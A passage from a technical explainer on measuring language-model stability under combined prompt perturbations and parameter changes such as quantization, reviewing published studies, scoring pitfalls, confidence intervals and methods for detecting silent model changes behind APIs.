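Dai and colleagues also used FI to try to improve a model. They merged Qwen2.5-Math-7B with HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model, both fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B. For each model they listed the top k percent of parameters by FI. If a parameter was on only one model's list, the merged model kept that model's value; otherwise, the ordinary merging rule applied.

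The experiments tested this with simple averaging and task arithmetic, which scales each model's changes and adds them to the original model. A third method, TIES, first discards part of each model's changes and then, for each parameter, keeps the larger of the two remaining changes. FI can be used to protect parameters at either stage. The table gives accuracy on the math and health questions in MMLU.

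| Merging method | Protection | Math | Health | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | None | 53.4 | 51.4 | 52.4 |
| Averaging | FI | 54.3 | 52.2 | 53.3 |
| Task arithmetic | None | 57.7 | 59.7 | 58.7 |
| Task arithmetic | FI | 57.3 | 59.8 | 58.6 |
| TIES | None | 56.5 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| TIES | FI, first stage | 58.3 | 60.6 | 59.5 |
| TIES | FI, second stage | 56.6 | 60.1 | 58.4 |

TIES with protection at the first stage scored best, 1.4 points above plain TIES and 0.8 above plain task arithmetic. Before merging, the math model scored 61.6 percent on math and the medical model 72.4 percent on health, an average of 67.0. Plain TIES scored 8.9 points below that average, so FI recovered about a sixth of the loss. Switching from averaging to task arithmetic gained 6.3 points without any protection.

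Protection also adds a setting to tune. Dai and colleagues tried ten values of k, from 1 to 10 percent, and chose one using a validation set. With averaging, accuracy rose and then fell as they protected more parameters, which makes sense because each protected position keeps only one model's value. But they did not try protecting random parameters, or those with a high Jacobian norm or SNIP score, so the gains may come from keeping some of each model's parameters intact, regardless of which ones. The experiment covers one pair of models, without repeated runs, so a change of one point is weak evidence for FI.

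### The missing joint test

None of these experiments changes a model's input and parameters at the same time, although Dai and colleagues define FI so that a single perturbation can include both. The experiments also don't compare a model's total sensitivity to input changes with its total sensitivity to parameter changes. FI couldn't make that comparison, because it normally gives both totals the same score.

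An engineer also can't use the separate input and removal results to decide whether a particular model needs more protection against altered inputs or against compression. The input tests alter ten pixels or 0.1 percent of the embedding dimensions, while the removal tests zero 1 to 15 percent of the parameters, without a common scale for comparing these amounts. The tests also mostly use different models. The input tests cover Qwen-VL, Pythia and the Qwen2.5 series, while the removal tests cover Qwen2, Llama and LLaVA, apart from the geography case study with its inconsistent label.

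The models range from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, so the results don't show how FI behaves in larger ones. No independent replication appears to have come out by December 2026, and the preprint's public record has no link to code. FI also needs gradients, which closed models don't expose. Dai and colleagues suggest influence functions as a text-only alternative for these models, but the standard version of that method, which traces a prediction back to training examples, needs gradients too.

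## Testing a model with inputs and parameters changed together

Separate tests measure the damage from altered inputs and from altered parameters, but the damage from both at once can be larger or smaller than the sum of the two. The first joint tests used small image classifiers. For language models, the best evidence comes from giving altered prompts to quantized models. The combined damage was larger than the sum in some of these tests and smaller in others, and which of these researchers find can depend on how they score the results.

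### Why the damages need not add up

A model multiplies weights by inputs, so when both change, the changes also multiply each other. If a weight w changes by a and its input x changes by b, the output changes by

(w + a)(x + b) − wx = wb + ax + ab

In a model that outputs wx, let the weight w be 2 and the input x be 3. Raising the weight by a = 0.2 adds 0.6 to the output, and so does raising the input by b = 0.3. Making both changes adds 1.26, which is 0.06 more than the sum of the separate effects. This extra 0.06 is the interaction, ab, and its sign depends on the signs of the two changes. If a were −0.2, the separate effects would cancel, but making both changes would lower the output by 0.06.

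When a whole layer's weight matrix W changes by D and its input x changes by d, the interaction is Dd. If D is random noise, the ratio of Dd to the noise's own effect, Dx, is typically about the same as the ratio of d to x. An input shift of 10 percent therefore produces an interaction about a tenth as large as the effect of the noise. For small random changes within one layer, adding the separate effects is a reasonable approximation.

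However, rounding errors don't always behave like random noise. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the ratio of signal to rounding noise at the point where the noise enters the model. Of the three tasks compared, GSM8K had the lowest ratio, mainly because the weight errors aligned more strongly with the activations that its math problems produced. The same rounding can therefore do more harm on some inputs than on others. The paper compared tasks, but altering a prompt also changes the activations, so it could change how much harm the rounding does.

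Larger interactions can come from the steps between the multiplications. A ReLU neuron whose inputs add up to −1 outputs zero. Suppose a typo and quantization each raise this total by 0.6. Neither change alone affects the output, but together they raise it to 0.2, so the whole effect comes from their interaction.

### A limit on the joint damage

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, published what they believe to be the first study of simultaneous worst-case changes to inputs and weights. They consider networks made of simple feed-forward layers and ask how far the right answer's lead over a rival can shrink. If every input can change by up to ε_x, and every weight in one hidden layer by up to ε_w, then

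fall in the lead ≤ B × (ε_w z + ε_x A W + ε_x A d ε_w)

Here z is the sum of the absolute values of the layer's inputs, d is the number of those inputs, and W is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one neuron in the layer. A and B are the most that the earlier and later layers can amplify a change. The first term covers the weight change alone, the second covers the input change alone, and the third, called the cross term, contains both budgets.

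Suppose A and B are 1, and the layer has 100 inputs that average 0.5, so z is 50. With W = 8, ε_x = 0.1 and ε_w = 0.01, the three terms are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. A lead of 1.35 is larger than the sum of the two separate limits (1.3) but smaller than the limit for both changes together (1.4), so it doesn't guarantee the right answer when both happen at once.

The formula uses the worst case at every step, so the cross term can only raise the limit. Real interactions can be positive or negative, so a tester can't use the formula to estimate them. A second version of the theorem allows changes in every layer. Each layer's amplification then grows from W to W + dε_w, and these factors multiply, so the limit rises quickly with the weight budget in a deep network.

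### A search and a score over both budgets

To find out how much accuracy a network loses, Tsai and colleagues search for harmful changes to the image and the weights together. At each step, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to both, move every pixel by 0.01 and every weight by 0.0005 in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any value that falls outside its allowed range. After 100 steps, the search may have found a pair of changes that does more harm than the changes found by searching the image and the weights separately.

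The paper doesn't specify whether the search can change the weights separately for each image. If it can, the test is much harsher than quantization, which changes the weights once for all inputs.

Repeating the search for many pairs of budgets produces a surface, with the two budgets as its horizontal axes and accuracy as its height. Tsai and colleagues use the volume under this surface as a joint score. The score depends on how far each axis extends, and models with opposite weaknesses can get the same score. Suppose a tester measures accuracy at only four points: with neither change, with the weight change, with the input change and with both. A model that scores 98, 90, 60 and 48 percent has the same average as one that scores 98, 60, 90 and 48, although the first is vulnerable to input changes and the second to weight changes.

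The experiments used small four-layer networks and MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Networks trained on adversarially altered images were less robust to weight changes than networks with standard training. Networks trained to withstand weight changes did only slightly better than standard networks on altered images.

The best joint method combined training on altered images with a penalty on sensitivity to weight changes, using a term from the theoretical limit. Its area was about 24 percent larger than with training on altered images alone. The penalty may not account for the whole gain, because Tsai and colleagues tuned each method separately. The two jointly trained networks used pixel budgets of 0.08 and 0.03, while the network trained only on altered images used 0.09.

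The MNIST result seems to conflict with *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025), which derives that stability to input changes implies stability to parameter changes, and vice versa. But the size of the parameter change the derivation covers depends on the data and the network's Jacobian, so it may be far smaller than the changes a tester cares about. Training against pixel changes could therefore protect a network from tiny weight changes but leave it more exposed to larger ones.

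### What carries over to language models

These methods don't transfer directly to language models. The theorems assume that each layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, but attention also multiplies together quantities that both depend on the input. The theorems' limit, like the one from the modular norm, is a product over layers and would be far too loose. The input budget also assumes that inputs can shift slightly, and words can't do this the way pixel values can.

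The search is possible when the weights are public, but it requires computing gradients for billions of parameters at every step. It might also reveal little, because Chen and colleagues' worst-case weight changes caused a collapse even at the smallest size they tried. The grid of budgets is easier to adapt, with the number of typos on one axis and the number of bits per parameter on the other.

Another approach is to run the two kinds of test separately and see whether their results agree. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared 65 versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, each trained to suppress certain knowledge. Results from tests that changed the model's internals mostly correlated positively with results from tests that changed its inputs. Three underlying factors accounted for 89 percent of the variation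 across all the tests. There was no clear correlation in a second set of only nine models. Each test made only one kind of change, so the study provides no evidence about how the two kinds interact.

### Altered prompts on quantized code models

Fang and colleagues tested 12 code-writing models of 350 million to 33 billion parameters under all four conditions needed to measure an interaction. Their mildest input change capitalized up to five letters, a much smaller change than the default typos in *Brittlebench*.

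The study made 126 comparisons. Altered prompts did less damage to the quantized version in 65 of them (the 51.59 percent mentioned earlier) and less damage to the original in 54, with seven ties. If quantization made no difference and the 119 untied comparisons were independent coin tosses, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a third of the time. The comparisons aren't independent, though, because two of the four benchmarks use the same problems as the other two and check the code more thoroughly.

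The paper's conclusion gives the quantized models' share as 59.72 percent. That figure matches the results on the MBPP and MBPP+ benchmarks alone, where the quantized version did better in 43 of 72 comparisons. On HumanEval and HumanEval+, it did better in 22 and worse in 29.

Quantization more often improved the robustness of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, while models above 7 billion more often did better in their original form. This pattern has large exceptions. The original LLaMA models did better than their quantized versions in 15 of 18 comparisons on the two HumanEval benchmarks, including most of those for the smallest model.

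At least one altered prompt changed the task. The original prompt was for a function that checks whether a tuple (a fixed list of values) "has any none value". Translation into German and back changed this phrase to "has no value". In Python, None is a particular value that a tuple can contain, so the two phrases mean different things. The quantized model still wrote the intended function, perhaps by relying on the example in the prompt, and Fang and colleagues present this as a case of greater robustness.

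The results with weight noise look stronger. When the noise was below 0.001 per weight, the original and quantized models performed about equally. At 0.005 and above, the original models generally collapsed, while the quantized models, especially the 8-bit ones, kept more of their performance. CodeGen-2B was an exception, because its original version tolerated more noise.

However, the quantized models may have looked more stable simply because the test added no noise to their quantized weights. Fang and colleagues added noise only to what they call "gradient-related parameters". They used PyTorch, which doesn't allow integers to carry gradients, and the bitsandbytes library stores quantized weights as integers. If the script selected parameters by whether they carried gradients, it would have skipped the quantized weights and disturbed only the parts of the model left at higher precision.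 The published code is worth checking before relying on the result.

### A score that ignores the starting point

Fang and colleagues compare each pair of models with a Relative Robustness Score (RRS):

RRS = points the original loses / points the quantized model loses

Fang and colleagues interpret a score above 1 as greater robustness in the quantized model, and they write that the score accounts for differences in clean accuracy, but the formula doesn't do this. Suppose altered prompts lower the original's accuracy from 60 to 50 percent and the quantized model's from 30 to 24. The score is 10/6, or 1.67, which favors the quantized model, even though that model lost a fifth of its clean accuracy and the original only a sixth. An earlier measure, which they replaced with this one, divides each loss by the model's own clean accuracy and would have favored the original.

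In this example, the joint damage is 60 − 24 = 36 points, the input damage is 10 and the parameter damage is 30, so the interaction is 36 − 10 − 30 = −4 points. For any four accuracies, the interaction equals the quantized model's loss from the input change minus the original model's loss, which here is 6 − 10. An RRS above 1 therefore means that the interaction in percentage points is negative, as long as the quantized model loses some accuracy when the input changes.

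The conclusion can change if the tester uses another scale, such as the odds of a right answer, which are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong.

| Scale | Original's loss | Quantized model's loss | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 6 | Quantized |
| Share of clean accuracy | 17% | 20% | Original |
| Odds of a right answer | 33% | 26% | Quantized |

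The share of clean accuracy is a sensible scale if every correct answer is equally likely to become wrong, whichever model gave it. Odds are better if an altered prompt shifts the log-odds of a correct answer by about the same amount in both models. A tester who doesn't know which assumption holds should report all four accuracies so readers can calculate the interaction on any scale.

RRS is also unreliable when the losses are small. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the score of 5.000 for DeepSeek-6.7B could mean that the original lost five problems and the quantized model lost one. If the quantized model loses none, the score is undefined. If altered prompts improve both models, a score above 1 means that the original improved more, although it is meant to show that the original lost more. Fang and colleagues report arrows instead of scores in some of these special cases.

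### Interaction or a lower starting point

A negative interaction doesn't always mean that quantization protects a model. Suppose an original model solves 80 HumanEval problems with clean prompts and 76 with altered ones. After quantization, the model fails two of those four lost problems even with clean prompts. It therefore solves 78 problems with clean prompts and the same 76 with altered ones. The original loses four problems when the prompts are altered and the quantized model loses two, so RRS is 2, but the quantized model never solves a problem that the original fails with the same prompt.

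This could explain part of what Fang and colleagues found. They report that 8-bit quantization lowered clean performance by 0.36 percent on average and 4-bit quantization by 1.19 percent. On HumanEval, 1.19 percent is at most about two problems, which is enough to affect the score when altered prompts cause only a few failures. The main table lists only RRS, so it doesn't show whether the quantized models were also more accurate on the altered prompts. That comparison would help distinguish real protection from the effect of lower clean performance.

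In Hu's experiment with software tools, the input change was a temporary tool error. Hu first ran 20 tasks without tool errors, then introduced errors only into the tasks that a model had completed. Under one set of instructions, the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B completed 19 tasks in the first run and the 4-bit version completed 10, so the 4-bit version could be tested with errors on only about half as many tasks.

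| Tasks included | Version with the higher success rate |
|---|---|
| Each version's own completed tasks | 4-bit, by 17.5 points |
| The nine tasks that both completed | Neither |
| All 20 tasks, counting those not completed as failures | 8-bit, by 28.3 points |

The 4-bit version appeared better because of the choice of tasks. It recovered from every error, but only on the ten tasks it could already do. The nine shared tasks are the fairest test of whether quantization affects recovery, though there are only nine and they may be the easier ones. Someone choosing which version to deploy needs the result for all 20 tasks.

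That result also depends on how strictly the tester scores the answers. Hu's main scoring accepted an arithmetic expression such as "200.0 * 0.5" in place of the final number, and the 8-bit version often submitted such expressions. Under that scoring, the 8-bit version led the 4-bit version by 28.3 points. When Hu rescored the same responses and required a plain number and exact formatting, the 4-bit version led by 15 points.

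### The reliability peak at 4 bits

In a much larger joint test, Ayadi and colleagues quantized LLaMA models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with six methods, at precisions from 2 to 8 bits, and applied their 15 input perturbations at two intensities, 4 and 16. They report that reliability peaks in moderately sized models at 4 bits and that quantization makes models more robust to these perturbations.

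The peak is in a score called AUCROC (Entropy), which measures whether a model is more uncertain when it is wrong. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy, by contrast, kept rising with the model's total number of bits (parameters multiplied by bits per parameter). The table gives the average results for the unquantized models on TriviaQA.

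| Model | Accuracy, clean | Intensity 4 | Intensity 16 | Entropy score, clean | Intensity 4 | Intensity 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 33.8 | 19.2 | 7.8 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 54.9 | 38.4 | 18.9 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 69.1 | 51.9 | 28.3 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 72.8 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

In the largest model, the entropy score rose as the perturbations became heavier, even though accuracy fell by more than 22 points. A high entropy score is useful for knowing when to distrust a model, but it doesn't mean the model is stable.

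These results also show the problem with comparing losses in points. At intensity 4, the 1-billion-parameter model lost 14.6 points and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 17.2, so an RRS calculated for this pair would favor the smaller model. But the smaller model lost a larger share of its clean accuracy, 43 percent compared with 25 percent.

The paper's tables give accuracy on altered prompts only for the unquantized models, so readers can't calculate an interaction from them. LLaMA-3-8B handled typos about as well after 4-bit quantization as before. If its accuracy on altered prompts had stayed exactly the same, the interaction would be the negative of the accuracy it lost on unaltered prompts. It would be negative only because the quantized model was less accurate on unaltered prompts to begin with.

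Ayadi and colleagues also favor 4 bits because these models are the most accurate on altered prompts for a given total number of bits. A 4-bit Qwen3-32B and a 16-bit Qwen3-8B, for example, both take up about 15 gigabytes. If the 32B model handles typos better, that is probably because it has four times as many parameters. Ayadi and colleagues attribute the advantage of 4 bits over 8 partly to the larger models that fit in the same space. Their advice is useful to someone with limited memory, but it isn't evidence that quantizing a particular model makes it more stable.

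### An interaction that changes sign

In *Compress and Forget*, Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026) directly measured how an input change and a parameter change interact. They gave models a text that repeatedly updates one fact, such as a person's favorite color, and asked for the latest value. Adding outdated values to the input makes the question harder without changing how to answer it. They varied the number of values from 1 to 96 and gave each model the same prompts at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision.

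When the values were words, Qwen2.5-7B answered at least 96 percent of the questions correctly at every precision with up to 32 values. With 64 values, accuracy was 81.0 percent at 16 bits and 68.3 percent at 4 bits. Quantization did little harm when there were few values, so most of this 12.7-point gap comes from the interaction between quantization and the number of values. Both models received the same 300 questions. The 16-bit model correctly answered 40 that the 4-bit model missed, and the 4-bit model correctly answered 2 that the 16-bit model missed.

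Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini showed the same pattern with fewer values. With 16 values, Mistral's accuracy fell from 44.0 percent at 16 bits to 37.4 percent at 4 bits. With 8 values, Phi's accuracy fell from 61.8 to 54.0 percent. Both models lost less accuracy at 8 bits, and Qwen showed no clear loss there.

Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati then estimated the interaction across all three models with a regression on log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. For words, each doubling of the number of values lowered the 4-bit models' log-odds by 0.046 more than the 16-bit models'. Over six doublings, from 1 value to 64, this multiplies the ratio of the 4-bit models' odds to the 16-bit models' odds by 0.76. When the values were numbers, such as a stock price, each doubling instead raised the 4-bit models' log-odds by 0.053 relative to the 16-bit models', which multiplies the same ratio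 by 1.37 over six doublings.

Nearly all the wrong answers in the tests with words were outdated values of the same fact. The researchers infer that 4-bit rounding makes similar words harder for a model to tell apart but leaves unrelated numbers distinct. The errors fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't examine the models' internal states to test it, and they used only one quantization library.

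The same experiment shows that a joint score that averages over budgets can hide a local failure. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati also calculated the area under each model's accuracy curve for words. Qwen's area was only 1.8 percent smaller at 4 bits than at 16, because the two versions performed almost equally until the prompt contained 64 values.

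## Running and reporting a combined assessment

No standard procedure exists for testing a model under input changes and parameter changes together, but a tester can assemble one from published methods. The tester keeps the task the same, measures how much the results vary when nothing changes, and runs the same questions under every combination of prompt change and weight change. The tester then searches for worst cases and calculates confidence intervals. Someone with only API access can still test altered prompts and check whether the provider has since changed the model.

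### Setting the task and the acceptable loss

Before seeing any results, the tester should choose the questions, the scoring rule, the output measures (such as accuracy, flips and total variation) and the largest acceptable loss. Calling a model stable means claiming that any loss is small, but a test may find no loss because it has too few questions to detect one.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests with bounds fixed in advance, which a model passes only if the data rule out a change larger than the bound. If the bound is 3 points, a model whose loss has a confidence interval of 1 to 2.5 points passes, even though the loss is real. A model with an interval of −1 to 5 points doesn't pass, because the data allow a loss above 3 points, although its true loss may be zero.

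### Variation when nothing changes

A model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs, partly because most chat systems are designed to draw each token at random from the output distribution. Setting the temperature to zero removes this cause by making the model always take the most probable token, but rounding can still change the answer.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, the next number above 1 that the format can store. Adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives 1, because each sum rounds down to 1.

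The order of additions depends on the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and on the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by Thinking Machines Lab, explains that a server whose arithmetic is repeatable for a given batch can still give a user different answers to the same request, because the batch depends on other users' requests.

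These differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent in one run, but "have" led "know" by 46.65 to 46.64 percent in another. After that word, the two answers continued from different text.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With BF16, more than 90 percent of the answers that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave to 500 math problems diverged at some point. Its accuracy on those problems was much steadier, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point across the 12 setups. The standard deviation was 9.2 points on the AIME 2024 math contest, but that test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

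Computing in 32 bits reduced the share of diverging answers on the 500 problems to 2.2 percent, but it takes twice the memory and time. Storing the weights in 16 bits and computing in 32 worked nearly as well and used 34 percent less memory than doing both in 32.

A tester who counts changed answers will also count differences that occur between runs of the same unaltered model. If that model changes 4 percent of its final answers between two runs, and an 8-bit version differs from the first run on 5 percent, quantization may have had almost no effect. The tester should therefore run the unaltered model on the clean prompts at least twice and calculate every output measure between those runs.

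Keeping the hardware and batch size the same throughout the test reduces this variation. Some software also keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the Thinking Machines Lab version slows matrix multiplication by about 20 percent, and its results still differ between GPU designs.

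Temperature zero helps even less when a model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task in many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that results varied at least as much at temperature zero as with random sampling, and that a 3-point gain measured in a single run could be chance. Agents therefore need several runs under every condition.

### Choosing the sizes and filling the grid

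The perturbation budgets should come from the planned use. For prompts, the tester can count typing errors in a sample of real messages, then use the typical rate as the light level and a rate few users exceed as the heavy level. For weights, the levels are the versions someone might deploy, each with its full quantization recipe. The experiment by Ayadi and colleagues comes closest to such a grid of prompt and weight levels.

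Every version of the model should receive the same altered prompts, because otherwise a difference between versions could come from different typos. If each of 400 questions is asked once unaltered and once with each of three random sets of typos at two levels, testing three versions of the model takes 400 × 7 × 3 = 8,400 answers.

The table gives invented results, in percent correct, for two models.

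| Weights | A, clean | A, light typos | A, heavy typos | B, clean | B, light typos | B, heavy typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 80 | 76 | 68 | 80 | 68 | 60 |
| 8-bit | 78 | 73 | 62 | 79 | 67 | 58 |
| 4-bit | 70 | 62 | 45 | 77 | 67 | 58 |

Model A copes better with typos at 16 bits, and model B copes better with quantization. For A, heavy typos alone cost 12 points and 4-bit quantization alone costs 10, but together they cost 35. The interaction is therefore 13 points of extra damage. For B, the separate losses are 20 and 3 points and the joint loss is 22, so the interaction is −1. (Calculated from accuracy instead of damage, the signs are reversed.)

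### Adding worst-case probes

Tests with random typos show little about what an attacker could do. A tester with access to the model's gradients can use the method in *How Perturbations Propagate* to search for harmful token replacements, along with the paper's random control. The tester should run the search separately on each version of the model, because the worst prompt for the 16-bit version may not be the worst for the 4-bit one. The tester must also discard replacements that change the correct answer.

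A tester without access to gradients can try many rewordings of each question and keep the one that does the most harm. This exaggerates the damage if the answers vary between runs. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 95 percent of the time, regardless of wording. If ten rewordings are each run once, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Rerunning the selected prompt several times shows whether its wording causes the failure.

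### Calculating confidence intervals

Since every version answers the same questions, the tester can compare them question by question. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which comes from earlier work by Miller:

standard error = √( Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Here dᵢ is the difference between the two scores on question i, d̄ is the average difference, and n is the number of questions. Suppose model A's fall from 80 to 78 percent at 8 bits was measured on 400 questions, with 20 answers changing from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. The standard error is 1.4 points, and the 95 percent interval for the loss runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points. Treating the two scores as coming from unrelated questions would widen the interval to −3.6 to 7.6 points. Even the narrower interval includes both no loss and a loss above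 a 3-point limit.

The same formula works for the interaction. For each question, the tester adds the scores under each change alone, then subtracts the scores under neither change and under both. Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a simple loss because it combines four uncertain numbers. With a separate set of 400 questions for each of the four conditions, the interval would run from about 4 to 22 points for model A's interaction and from about −10 to 8 for model B's. Using the same questions in all four conditions usually narrows these intervals.

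Results from three sets of typos in the same question are not independent. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) makes the same point about repeated runs. If a model gives identical answers every time, running 30 questions ten times produces 300 results but no more information than the first 30. Treating all 300 as independent would make the standard error about three times too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* avoids this mistake by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, to calculate uncertainty. *evalci* (2026) is a free software library that calculates paired and clustered intervals from ordinary test results.

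These formulas assume that averages follow a normal distribution, an assumption that is unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against relying on it when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommends a paired Bayesian method for comparing two models.

### One score or a profile

A single score lets people rank twenty models when choosing among them, or set a threshold for taking action when operating a system. To use nine separate accuracies for either purpose, they must first decide how much each one matters.

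But a simple average can hide the most important difference between models, which is how they do in their worst case. Models A and B both average 68.2 percent over the grid, although A's worst result is 45 percent and B's is 58 percent. The volume under the accuracy surface, which Tsai and colleagues use, has the same weakness.

An average is more informative when each condition is weighted by how often it occurs in actual use. Suppose 70 percent of prompts are clean, 25 percent have light typos and 5 percent have heavy ones. At 8 bits, A averages 76.0 percent and B 75.0. At 4 bits, A averages 66.8 percent and B 73.6. B is the better choice for a company that plans to use 4-bit models, while at 8 bits the two models are nearly equal. Another simple rule is to require a minimum score in every planned condition. If the minimum is 55 percent, A fails at 4 bits but passes at 8.

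A single score also depends on the choice of output measure, as *How Perturbations Propagate* shows with GPT-2. When the share of randomly replaced characters rose from 30 to 50 percent, the generated text moved further from the original (from 0.88 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the text is under the model, fell from 7.2 to 6.7, so a stability score based on it would have improved as more characters were replaced. The study also measured changes in hidden states and attention, which gave still other profiles of the six kinds of perturbation.

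The best approach is to publish the full grid and, for ranking, add a score whose weights the tester fixed in advance. Readers with different plans can apply their own weights to the grid.

### A composite score

Karimov and Alekberli (2026), in *An Information-Geometric Framework for Stability Analysis of Large Language Models*, combine four quantities into one score:

E* = U − S / (1 + 0.5 I + 0.5 C)

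U is performance on the task, S is uncertainty or disorder, I is the consistency of the model's outputs, and C covers behavior such as safe refusals and well-calibrated confidence. The benchmark's protocol set both weights to 0.5 in advance, without fitting them to observed failures. Karimov and Alekberli analyzed 80 existing records from four models in 20 scenarios. They did not change any model's parameters, so the results provide no evidence about stability under parameter changes.

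Karimov and Alekberli report that E* was higher than a simpler score, U − S, in all 80 cases. The formula guarantees this whenever S, I and C are positive, because dividing S by a number greater than 1 makes the penalty smaller. They acknowledge that the link between S and the size of the gain is partly built in, but still present the higher scores as support for the formula.

I and C also have very little influence on the score. The denominator ranged only from 1.84 to 1.97, and at the average S of 0.064, a change across that full range moves the score by about 0.002. That helps explain why the models stayed in the same order under all the weights Karimov and Alekberli tried.

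S is harder to interpret. The paper defines it as the level of external disturbance or ambiguity in a scenario, and all four models faced the same 20 scenarios. Yet the average S was 0.012 for Grok-3 and 0.148 for Gemini-1.5, so S probably also reflects how each model responded. If so, it mixes the size of a perturbation with its effect, and a stability test needs to measure those separately.

### Testing through an API

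Test results obtained through an API apply only to the model the provider was serving at the time. Providers can quantize, fine-tune or replace a model without notice, so the tester needs a way to detect when the results are out of date.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of sampled answers to the same prompts. One set comes from the API and the other from a trusted copy of the model, or from the same API at an earlier date. They count the positions at which two answers have the same token or character and calculate

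difference = agreement within set 1 + agreement within set 2 − 2 × agreement between sets

If pairs of 50-token answers match at 10 positions on average within each set but at 8 between the sets, the difference is 10 + 10 − 2 × 8 = 4. The tester then shuffles the answers between the two sets many times to see how often chance produces a difference this large.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77 percent across several kinds of alteration, including quantization and watermarking. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints (hosted copies) of Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

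Outputs can differ without being worse. In a coding test, the measured difference explained only 39 percent of the variation in accuracy gaps between endpoints. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the model is unchanged. Together.ai had disclosed that it used quantization, yet all its tested endpoints passed. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company.) In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of three methods reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

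Continuous monitoring needs a cheaper test. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the letter "x" and compare the average log-probabilities of the first output token between two periods. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints. No provider confirmed any of them, and the method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware. It also needs log-probabilities, and only 23 percent of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

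*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the output text. The method looks for prompts on which the top two candidates for the first output token are almost exactly tied at temperature zero, so that a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. In the paper's analysis, how easily a tester can detect a small weight change h depends on hᵀGh, the denominator in the formula for FI. As the temperature approaches zero, this quantity goes to zero for prompts with a single most likely token and grows without limit for nearly all changes when the top tokens are tied.

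These prompts are useful for detecting changes because they are unusually fragile, but that also makes them unsuitable for estimating how much users would notice. Small samples can also cause false alarms. When two tokens are equally likely, three samples will all give the same token a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore combined up to five prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. Over 23 days, they found eight such changes across 53 endpoints. One matched a public notice that Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model.

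Legitimate differences between providers can also trigger alarms. *AgentProv* (2026) finds that a provider's own system prompt can make text-based tests falsely indicate that the provider has substituted another model, so it compares the model's choices of software tools instead. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for a range of legitimate settings. It needs 200 requests, costing less than $0.16 in total, and a few minutes of computing on a local copy of the claimed model. After an alarm, the tester should repeat the prompt tests to see whether the change matters for the task.

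### What a stability claim must state

- The exact model version, the test date, and the tester's level of access.
- The task, the number of questions, the scoring rule and the output measures.
- The kind and size of each input change, and how the tester checked that the right answer stayed the same.
- The kind and size of each parameter change, with the full quantization recipe or noise rule.
- Whether the changes were random or worst-case, and how extensive any search was.
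- The results with neither change, each change alone, and both together.
- The variation between repeated runs of the unaltered model, with the hardware and sampling settings.
- Confidence intervals, and the largest loss that the tester had decided in advance to accept.
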